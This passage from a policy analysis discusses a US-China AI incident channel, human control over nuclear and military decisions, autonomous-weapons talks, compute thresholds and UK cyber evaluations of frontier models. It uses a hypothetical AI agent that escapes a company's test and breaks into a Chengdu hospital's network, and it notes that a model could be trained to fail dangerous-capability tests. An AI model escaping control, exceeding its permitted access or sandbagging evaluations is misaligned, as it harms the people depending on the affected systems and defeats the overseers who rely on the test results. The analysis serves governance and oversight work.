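Officials who receive the company's report must judge whether it is serious enough to pass on. In September, Bessent described the threshold as incidents that could affect national security. In November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he described it as "serious incidents". The loss of one hospital's records is clearly serious, but an official could argue for hours about whether it affects national security.

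Outside experts have proposed more specific triggers, which would apply to the Chengdu case at different times. Triolo suggests that one likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Under that test, the duty to warn begins when the agent enters the network, perhaps hours before the records fail. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital. That trigger would cover the Chengdu case, but only after the damage was done. Elmgren and Koh define an incident as an event in which an AI system endangers life or property in a way that requires "an urgent large-scale response". Disruption at one hospital might not meet that standard.

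An early trigger produces more warnings, including many about intrusions that would have done no harm, and officials may start to ignore them. Warnings from a late trigger are easier to take seriously but give the victim less time. The two governments could use both triggers, with engineers exchanging routine notices at Triolo's threshold and senior officials getting involved at Chan's.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, divides incidents by cause into accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. She adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems, or infrastructure of similar importance, should quickly reach the leaders of both countries. Her division is useful for deciding what to do afterwards, but not for deciding whether to open the line, because the victim doesn't yet know the cause. Elmgren and Koh face the same problem when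 they exclude clearly adversarial incidents that investigators have traced to a state. It would be safer to base the threshold on what both sides can observe, such as which systems have failed and how many people depend on them.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren make agreeing on such terms the first task of a standing dialogue. The other tasks are routine information sharing, notification procedures, and a joint review after each incident. The review may matter more than it sounds, since it would let the two sides correct a threshold that had produced too many or too few warnings.

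### Who answers, and what they exchange

The warning must reach someone who can understand it and has permission to act. Existing lines meet neither requirement well. The Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, according to Elmgren and Koh, and the people using it don't need to know anything about AI. They propose that civilians run the new channel. The State Department would lead the American side, with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already has agreements with the main American developers to test models before release. The Chinese foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's leading AI regulator.

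Triolo also expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, whom the governments could place in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Such staff are scarce. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* recommends bringing in specialists from outside government, because both governments are just beginning to form positions and recruit experts.

The Chinese host is harder to choose. Rush Doshi, who led the American side in negotiating the Biden-era dialogue, complains in Mint's *US and China pursue guardrails to stop AI rivalry* that Beijing limited the substance of the talks by putting its foreign ministry in charge instead of a technical body. That experience favours another option Elmgren and Koh mention, having the Cyberspace Administration lead.

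Once the right people are in touch, the hospital's engineers need fairly simple facts: when the agent escaped, which internet addresses it is using, what the company told it to do, and whether anyone has stopped it. A standard form in both languages would save time and reduce mistranslation. Elmgren and Koh suggest adapting existing reporting templates, such as the one for AI incidents from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Exchanging this information could keep the agent out of other hospitals and keep Chinese officials from retaliating in the meantime, but even a perfect exchange would not repair the first hospital's records.

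### What a message could prove

Suppose American officials tell Beijing that an agent escaped from a company's test at 2:10, list the addresses it has used, and add that the company shut it down at 6:40. Chinese engineers can check much of this against the affected hospital's records. If the addresses match and the activity stops at 6:40, the Americans evidently know which agent was responsible and have some control over it. If they also name a clinic in another city that hadn't noticed the agent on its network, that is some evidence of good faith, because an attacker would normally keep quiet about a victim that was unaware of the intrusion.

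None of this proves that the intrusion was an accident. An attacker would also know the addresses and could stop at any time. The company could hand over the agent's instructions and activity logs, but Beijing would then be relying on files the other side had prepared.

The message can still change the odds. By Bayes' rule, the odds of an accident after a message equal the odds beforehand multiplied by how much likelier the message is after an accident than after an attack:

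$$\frac{P(\text{accident}\mid\text{message})}{P(\text{attack}\mid\text{message})}=\frac{P(\text{accident})}{P(\text{attack})}\times\frac{P(\text{message}\mid\text{accident})}{P(\text{message}\mid\text{attack})}.$$

In an example with invented numbers, Chinese officials at first consider an accident and an attack equally likely. They believe that Washington would send a prompt message after 90% of accidents, and would send the same message as a cover story after 30% of attacks. If a message comes, the odds of an accident are 0.9 to 0.3, or three to one, so the probability of an accident rises from 50% to 75%. If no message comes, the odds are 0.1 to 0.7 and the probability falls to about 13%, so silence looks much more suspicious than it did before the channel existed.

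Now suppose that American companies report so slowly that only 40% of accidents lead to a prompt message. A message then raises the probability of an accident to 57%, and silence lowers it to 46%, so Beijing learns little either way. It would be dangerous for Beijing to expect a prompt message after 90% of accidents when the American system delivers one after only 40%. Most accidents would then produce no prompt message, and Beijing would mistake the silence for strong evidence of an attack. Each government should therefore tell the other how quickly its companies have to report, and where they don't have to report at all.

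### Hotlines that worked and lines that went unanswered

Washington and Moscow faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, an American working paper warned that a government could mistake an accident or an unauthorised act for a deliberate one and respond too fast and too hard (recounted in Miller 2020). Diplomats also lacked a fast, reliable way to send urgent messages. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl 2024, in Lawfare) recounts the Soviet ambassador's memory of handing such messages to a telegraph runner and praying that he wouldn't stop to chat with a girl on the way.

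The 1963 US-Soviet hotline let leaders exchange messages quickly, but it did not require either side to send any. It carried text, which gave each side time to read carefully before replying. Leaders used it dozens of times, including during the Six-Day War of 1967 and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

The US-Soviet accidents agreement of 1971 required each country to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. The owner of the weapon also had to try to make it harmless. This is the closest precedent for an AI channel because it covered unexplained incidents and required notification even if nobody had established intent. The precedent is imperfect because governments owned the nuclear weapons and knew roughly where they were, whereas private companies own most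 AI agents and may be the last to realise what their agents have done.

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two powers agreed to create in 1987, added routine contact. Staff in each capital work around the clock and have exchanged thousands of notices about missile tests and treaty matters, nearly all of them unremarkable. When Russia suspended the New START arms treaty in 2023, it stopped sending the notices that the treaty required but said it would keep reporting missile launches under an older agreement. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a post for the Institute for Security and Technology, makes a similar case for "a habit of talking" between Washington and Beijing. Elmgren and Koh would keep the AI channel in regular use for the same reason. They would also staff it like the American center, which has a State Department official as director and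 a senior military officer as deputy, except that the deputy would come from CAISI.

China and the United States have had hotlines too, including a line between their presidents since 1998, the defence link since 2008 and a line for cybercrime since 2016. The trouble has been getting Beijing to answer. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, describe the record:

- In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, Jiang Zemin refused Bill Clinton's call for several days.
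- In 2001, after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided, the Chinese foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador.
- In 2022, during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, the American defence secretary and the country's top general could not reach their counterparts.
- In 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call on the defence link.

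Elmgren and Koh say the 1999 and 2001 calls went unanswered, while Freeman and McFarland describe long delays. For a hospital under attack, a long delay would be almost as bad as no answer.

Freeman and McFarland give three reasons for this behaviour. Chinese leaders believe hotlines encourage American forces to operate close to China by making it safer to do so. Chinese strategists also see a crisis as a chance to gain leverage. Finally, officials below the top leadership are afraid to speak to foreigners until the leadership has decided how to respond, which can take days.

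These reasons apply unevenly to AI. Beijing gains little by leaving an AI agent loose in a hospital, unlike in the case of a patrol near China's coast. The defence link did work in the autumn of 2020, when China feared an imminent American attack and wanted reassurance. General Mark Milley used the link to assure his Chinese counterpart that Donald Trump was not about to manufacture a crisis before the election. An expert interviewed by the Institute for Security and Technology (2024) likewise said that China typically prefers private, direct messages when it genuinely fears escalation. Beijing would therefore probably take the call about Chengdu, but it would probably be slower to make one about a Chinese agent in Ohio, because someone senior would have to approve the admission.

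A text line would help with part of this. Freeman and McFarland cite Ruhl's suggestion that such a system let the recipient acknowledge a message without formally replying, so a junior official could confirm receipt without committing the leadership to anything. The official could also pass the addresses to the hospital while the leadership decided what to say.

### Could a rival use the channel to deceive or spy?

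A government that had attacked the hospital on purpose could use the channel to call it an accident and ask for patience while the damage spread. It could also send false alarms that led the other side to disconnect important systems. Even honest messages carry risks, because a rival could ask how the agent got in and when the engineers noticed, and learn from the answers how well the engineers defend their networks. Neither government can assume the other will hold back. In November, Trump told Fox News, "We spy on China, they spy on us," according to Outlook India's *Trump*.

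The best protection against deception is to check every message and keep up defenses regardless of what it says. The hospital can block the listed addresses whether or not it believes the explanation. If the activity continues after the sender has said it stopped, the false statement is evidence against the sender. A government can already lie through its embassy, where its claims are usually vaguer and harder to test.

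Spying is harder to rule out. Elmgren and Koh would limit the channel to factual, technical information and exclude intelligence exchange and arguments over blame. Chan suggests starting with technical information that isn't sensitive. But some of the most useful facts are sensitive. If the agent entered through an unknown flaw in common hospital software, Chinese engineers would need to know about the flaw to fix it, and the same knowledge would let someone attack American hospitals that use the software. Washington could ask the software's maker to release a patch everywhere at once, but until the patch was ready, Washington would have to choose between helping Chengdu and protecting its own hospitals. Triolo therefore thinks the channel's durability will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

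Some firm opponents of limits on AI support dialogue or a crisis channel despite the risk. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports crisis channels because they would not constrain American developers, but opposes any drift towards enforceable limits. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, backs dialogue but says it must not drift towards "global governance", according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The American proposal in September also left out chip controls, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. That gives Beijing less opportunity to demand chips in return for using the channel.

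## Human control over nuclear and other military decisions

A warning about a runaway AI agent does little good unless someone reads it before the other side retaliates. The United States and China have twice indicated that they want people to make the most serious military decisions, first about nuclear weapons in Lima in 2024 and then about military action more broadly in Shenzhen in 2026. Under both promises, software could still do most of the work that goes into a decision, as long as a person makes the final choice.

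### The sentence from Lima

In May 2024, State Department official Paul Dean said the United States had committed to keeping humans in control of its nuclear weapons and would welcome similar statements from China and Russia, according to Asia Financial's *US Asks China to Declare AI Will Never Control Its Nuclear Arms*. By then, China had declined another round of nuclear arms-control talks.

Six months later, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) contains nearly the same sentence. The presidents signed no agreement, but each government can cite the other's published text. The American readout adds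 that the leaders stressed developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese readout does not include this, so nuclear use is the only military decision that both texts cover.

In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the statement the first of its kind between the two countries and a basic principle to build on. He saw no imminent risk that anyone would give AI control of nuclear weapons, and he had no assurance that Donald Trump would keep to the understanding. The two countries have built little on it since. When Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, they agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

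### What Bessent reported from Shenzhen

Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding in a CNBC interview on 20 November 2026, and his wording shifted during it. The Straits Times quotes him as first saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's term for AI). In the same sentence he said that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later he said that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement.

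The first version covers every military decision, including where to send a supply truck. The second covers only major actions, and the third may cover only the moment when an operation begins. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", since an officer who watches a screen while software directs an attack is involved in it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. When NBC asked Trump what the minimum limits on AI would be, he replied that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to 張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*.

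Xinhua reported that Xi called in Shenzhen for AI to stay under human control. His statement is broader than Bessent's version because it covers civilian AI, and "control" is the stronger word, but it doesn't mention military decisions. Xinhua put it among Xi's own remarks, while the passage on what both sides agreed covers the action plan for the relationship. Xinhua also reported that Trump proposed cooperation on super intelligence, farm products and energy, but did not mention a promise about weapons.

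Bessent's account is still credible because he was in the room and China had publicly taken a similar position. TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* reports that Jiang Bin, a Chinese defence ministry spokesman, had said weapons must stay under human control. However, all the press coverage of the understanding relies on one interview, with no official text to support it.

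The Lima commitment is much firmer than the Shenzhen understanding, though narrower, because its text is public. Nobody has published what Trump and Xi said to each other in Shenzhen, so if one government accused the other of breaking the understanding, the two would first have to argue about what it was. A Chinese officer drafting rules for a new command system would also have no public text to work from, whereas the Lima sentence is on the Chinese foreign ministry's website. An unwritten promise can still be legally binding. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice held Norway to an oral assurance that its foreign minister had given Denmark about Greenland, but the minister had made a note of his words and Norway did not dispute them. The action plan that the presidents ordered in Shenzhen would be an obvious place to write down their understanding.

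### Where in a decision the human stands

A leader's decision is one of five stages in a nuclear alert, and software can do some or all of the work at each stage. Satellites and radars collect signals (sensing), and someone concludes from them that an attack is under way (warning). Staff officers prepare possible responses and may favour one (recommending). The leader chooses a response (authorising), and crews carry out the order (executing).

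Human judgement may have mattered most at the warning stage. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, thought a real first strike would involve far more and knew that the system was new, so he reported, correctly, that the alarm was false. Petrov had no launch authority, so the Lima sentence, read literally, doesn't cover his role. A government could replace him with software that passed the alarm straight to the leadership and still truthfully say that a human controlled the decision to use nuclear weapons.

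The same objection applies when AI only recommends actions. Asia Financial mentions an experiment in which researchers put five AI models through simulated conflicts and found that they tended to escalate, in some cases to nuclear weapons without warning. Those models date from 2023 or earlier, and current ones may behave differently. Still, a leader who sees only the options a model has prepared can choose freely among them without ever learning what it left out. Jiang criticised the American military for "allowing AI to excessively affect war decisions", so Chinese officials evidently recognise that AI can shape a decision without making it.

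Carrying out a launch order raises a different problem, because a leader can give the order in advance. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to transmit launch orders if a nuclear strike destroyed the leadership. People who worked on it say that the leadership had to activate it first and that officers in a bunker had to take the last step. If a government removed the officers from such a system, the leader who switched it on could still claim to have made the decision, perhaps hours before software determined that the conditions for launch had been met.

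American policy has at times gone further than the Lima sentence. In its *Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" means the promise also covers the stages before the decision.

| Stage | Lima, 2024 | Shenzhen, as Bessent described it | American policy, 2022 |
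|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Open | Open | Covered where critical |
| Warning | Open | Unclear | Covered |
| Recommending | Open | Unclear | Covered |
| Authorising | Covered for nuclear weapons | Covered for major actions | Covered for nuclear weapons |
| Executing | Open | Open once a person has launched the operation | Covered |

The two entries are marked "unclear" because raising an alarm or drafting a plan may or may not count as one of the "military decisions" in Bessent's first version.

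### Approval in a few minutes

Even at the stage all three formulas cover, a human with the final say can add very little to the decision. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and detecting it, assessing the threat and reaching the leader use up much of that time. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that a president would have six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen. In that time he can ask a few questions, but he can't examine the satellite data or find out why a model classified a signal as a missile, so he can only accept the model's conclusion or reject it on instinct.

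During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both airmen, after the system classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. Had they waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed. Because a human approved the shot, it would have satisfied a rule that required only human involvement.

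Psychologists call this tendency to accept a machine's output automation bias. How often an officer rejects the machine's recommendations is a poor measure of it. Suppose that in exercises a machine recommends 100 strikes, of which 90 are justified and ten are mistakes. One officer rejects nine of the justified strikes and one of the mistakes. That is a tenth of each group, so she has shown no ability to tell good advice from bad. A second officer also rejects ten strikes, but eight of them are mistakes, so his review stops most of the mistaken ones. To do as well, an officer usually needs information that the machine didn't supply, time to use it, and superiors who won't punish a refusal.

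Military competition reduces the time people have to make decisions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese armed forces have sought to use AI to decide faster than their adversaries. He also fears that without clear limits on which decisions stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. The Pentagon expected China to keep much of its nuclear arsenal at higher readiness by 2030, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. A leader whose nuclear forces can launch within minutes can decide that quickly, and has reason to if an enemy might destroy them first.

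### A promise that costs little and is hard to check

The nuclear promise was easy to make because neither government wanted to give up the decision. No leader gains much by letting software start a nuclear war without him, and Sullivan's remark about the absence of imminent risk amounts to admitting that the promise changed nobody's plans. The Shenzhen version could be more restrictive if anyone took "any military decisions" literally. Warships already carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a sailor would be too slow. On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones, as Frudd reports. Nothing suggests that the Shenzhen commitment has altered that plan, and the word "major" probably allows it.

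Checking either promise would be extremely difficult. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors could look at a missile and count its warheads, which a crew can't change quickly. An inspector of a command system might watch two officers turn their keys and confirm that the software will not send an order without them, but a technician could install a different version that evening. The inspector would also have to know that the bunkers run the same software as the demonstration, and could not tell even from the complete code whether officers in practice approve whatever appears on the screen.

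Neither country would allow such an inspection anyway. An expert who understood how launch orders travel would know a lot about how to block or forge them, and a government that feared a surprise attack would be reckless to give that knowledge to its most likely attacker. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the Shenzhen understanding.

### What a norm can do without inspectors

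Promises that nobody can verify may still change what armed forces buy and how they train. Once a government has adopted a rule on human control, officials can write it into the specifications for a new command system, and the contractor then has to build a console that requires human input before proceeding. Instructors can plant false recommendations in exercises to test whether officers catch them. Military lawyers and legislators can cite the rule when a commander wants to skip a step it requires.

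The United States has done some of this without any agreement with China. A Pentagon directive of 2012, revised in 2023, required designers of autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also required senior officials to review many of these weapons before development and again before use. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 to preserve human responsibility and skills as the armed forces adopt AI, but Congress has not passed them. Chinese officials can't sue their government or easily criticise it, so a norm there depends much more on whether the leadership wants it.

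An unverified norm of human control seems likely to hold for the decision to launch nuclear weapons but to erode on the battlefield. Secretly breaking the norm would bring little benefit in the nuclear case, because a system that retaliates automatically deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. A government that built one and hid it would risk an accidental war and get hardly any deterrence in return, so it has good reason to comply even without inspections. With conventional weapons, a drone force that chooses its targets without waiting for approval gains from its speed whether or not the enemy knows about it, and each side has good reason to suspect the other of cheating.

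It would help if each side published what it means by "human control". Washington and Beijing could state, for example, that they will not treat an alarm as an attack until people have compared readings from two independent kinds of sensor. Such a statement would give officers on both sides a specific rule to train for without revealing how orders are transmitted.

### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

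Other governments have sought broader agreement than the United States and China have reached. In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which is not legally binding. States that endorse it agree to test military AI rigorously, to have senior officials oversee its most consequential uses, to train personnel to resist automation bias, and to be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The first version also called for human control over all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped that line from the final text in November 2023.

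The principle of human control over nuclear decisions reappeared at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. At the first, in The Hague in 2023, the United States and China both endorsed a general call to action. The second, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a more detailed blueprint that included the principle. About 60 countries endorsed the blueprint, including the United States, but China declined.

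Two months later Xi accepted the shorter sentence in Lima. When a reporter asked whether Beijing had changed its position, Sullivan left that for China to explain. The wording suggests that Beijing may not have needed to change it. The Seoul text covers the warnings and advice that reach a leader and the execution of his order, while the Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. China may also have been reluctant to sign the Seoul text because American allies had drafted it.

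At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a set of principles. The United States did not endorse them, despite its earlier support, and neither did China.

### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

The oldest of these efforts deals with execution, which the Lima and Shenzhen formulas mostly don't address. Since 2014, parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers, have discussed weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention after someone activates them. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates such a weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when or where. A remotely piloted drone doesn't qualify if its operator chooses the target, and some autonomous weapons use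 no AI.

A general could comply fully with the Shenzhen understanding by ordering an offensive himself, even if he used thousands of drones that would then select which people to kill. China's official position is similarly permissive. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, China supported banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, whose defining features included the absence of any human control throughout the whole process and no means of stopping the weapon. The ban would therefore not cover a weapon that its operator could recall.

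The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, the day after Bessent's interview. A group of government experts had already agreed on elements of possible rules, but not on whether the rules would be binding. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, and around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection could block the proposal. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections had also forced several formal meetings to be cancelled that week.

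After negotiating past four in the morning, the parties gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as calling this a "significant achievement", although the UN secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN committee the month before. The mandate is an advance on open-ended discussion because the experts now have an instrument to write and a deadline, but it leaves the veto in place.

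Some observers and former military officials therefore want states to be ready to negotiate outside the convention, according to InfoCom's Greek news report *ΟΗΕ: Συμφωνία για νέες συζητήσεις περί αυτόνομων όπλων εντός διετίας* (2026). Governments left the same forum to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Each time they had a treaty within about two years, but the United States, China and Russia joined neither.

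## What a limit on dual-use capabilities would measure

The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions ban objects that an inspector can recognise. Nobody can tell by looking at an AI model's weights what the model can do, so a limit on dual-use AI would have to apply to something else, such as the compute used in training, the model's score on tests of dangerous skills, its release, or how people use it.

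| Limit on | What officials would count | Who can observe it | How a party could comply and defeat the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations that went into the model | The developer and the data centre; outsiders only with technical checks | Train a dangerous model more efficiently, below the line |
| Tested capability | Scores on agreed tests | Testers with full access to the model | Submit a weaker version, or train the model to fail the test |
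| Release or access | Published weights, and customers' permissions | Anyone, for published weights; otherwise mainly the company | Keep the model private and attack with it |
| Use | Attacks on forbidden targets | Victims, if they notice and can trace the attack | Prepare attacks without launching them, or act through others |

A limit on compute can apply before training starts, because a developer knows roughly how much compute a run will need. A limit on tested capability can apply only once there is a model to test. By the time a test shows that the model is too dangerous, its weights already exist and someone could copy them. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, therefore prefers to prevent the training of such models. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that favours strict limits on AI, but the point about timing does not depend on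 that view.

### Compute thresholds in American and European rules

Regulators adopted compute thresholds quickly, although *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) found that researchers had written little about their purpose. Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 operations. The companies had to describe their safety tests and how they protected the models' weights. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

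Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended that reporting requirement. An export rule that the Biden administration issued the same month also set a threshold of 10^26, above which companies needed a licence to send unpublished model weights abroad. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, days before companies had to comply. California's 2025 law on frontier models uses the same threshold and also counts compute used for later fine-tuning.

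The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, report serious incidents and secure the weights, though it may argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk. These duties began to apply in August 2025.

None of these thresholds stopped anyone from training a model. Officials used compute to decide which developers to examine more closely, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends. Compute is easy to measure, but it is "only a very imperfect proxy for risk". A treaty that banned all training runs above a compute threshold would rely on that proxy much more heavily.

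Whether a compute limit would cover DeepSeek's largest V4 model could depend on the threshold chosen. Pre-training the model took about 10^25 FLOP, which is near the European threshold but only a tenth of the American one. A developer could stay below a threshold by distilling a larger model, if the rule didn't count the compute used to train the larger model. The rule would also have to count the compute used in post-training.

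### How a threshold decays

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, through better network designs, cleaner data and more efficient training. If a capability takes $C_0$ FLOP today, and the requirement falls by a factor of $r$ each year, then after $t$ years it takes

$$C(t)=\frac{C_0}{r^{t}}.$$

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, what takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years (10^26 / 9). If it falls sixfold each year, it will take about 2.8 × 10^24 (10^26 / 36). In either case, a ban on training runs above 10^26 FLOP would by then permit the model it was written to prevent.

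Estimates of the rate vary widely. *Certified Safe* (2024) cites a finding that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Barnett's survey of more recent work gives a range of three to 60 a year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models on a common scale of ability by combining their scores on 38 tests. Their direct estimates of the yearly factor run from two to 400, with a median of about ten, but they consider these estimates unreliable.

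The size of the building that inspectors would have to look for depends on this difference. The figures in the last column below are based on an assumed speed of 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each H100 chip, about 40% of its rated speed.

| Yearly fall | Compute needed after two years | H100s needed for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 |
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,200 |
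| Sixfold | 2.8 × 10^24 | 800 |
| Tenfold | 10^24 | 290 |
| Sixtyfold | 2.8 × 10^22 | 8 |

At threefold a year, a developer would still need a sizeable data centre, while at sixtyfold one server would be enough. The sixtyfold rate is unlikely to last for two years across all the skills that worry governments, but even the rates in the middle of the table would be a problem for anyone relying on a fixed threshold.

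The decay might be slower under a treaty than it has been without one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains in training efficiency between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large runs more than small ones. Developers replaced an older network design with the transformer, and they found a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. If that is right, someone training on a small cluster gains less than the commonly quoted rate of progress implies, and a cap that stopped runs from growing would also slow the decay. However, the finding rests partly on extrapolation and covers only pre-training.

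A treaty could lower the threshold every year. Each cut would bring more universities and ordinary companies under the rule, and negotiators would have to guess the rate in advance. Barnett would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, and suggests regular interviews with researchers as one way to check compliance. This would address the cause of the threshold's decay, but the same research makes civilian AI cheaper, and interviewers can't easily discover what researchers choose not to mention.

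### The British cyber tests

Tests measure the ability itself, which is closer to what governments fear. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published a series of cyber-attack test results that show what such a measure might look like.

AISI's simplest tests are "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model must break into a small, self-contained system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The hardest, expert-level tasks require at least ten years of human experience. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

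A real attack takes many steps, so the institute also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model averaged 16. The range had no defenders and did not penalize models for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside.

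The institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the institute hardened the network and did not plant a way in. The model had to obtain a scrambled form of the administrator's password for the part of the network that held a fictional company's research. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

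These results don't show that the model could break into any well-run company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the network was small and had no human defenders, and that the testers had turned off one of Windows' main protections for technical reasons. It also reports that a mistake in the router settings let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

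Suppose a treaty banned any model that completed The Last Ones in more than half its attempts. The Mythos Preview that the institute tested in April would have been legal, because it succeeded in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version, also called Mythos Preview, succeeded in six of ten. That version would have been illegal. A treaty would therefore have to require new tests as training continued.

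It would also need many more attempts. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 7% to 65% with three successes in ten attempts, and from 26% to 88% with six. The intervals overlap so much that luck could explain much of the difference between the two versions.

Tests also stop being useful once models can solve them. The Astra models solved Zero Energy the first time the institute used it, and two governments would probably need more than five months just to agree on a replacement.

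### Why a low score proves little

A model's score depends on how many tokens it is allowed to produce, which testers cap to control costs. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of cyber task that leading models could complete 80% of the time from about two hours of expert work to about 14. No model finished The Last Ones with a cap below 30 million tokens.

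A test with a modest token budget could miss a forbidden ability. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8% of tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and the average run at the higher budget cost only about $10. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens. The gains showed no sign of levelling off and required no special skill from the person running the model. A treaty could set the token budget for tests, but an attacker could use a larger one.

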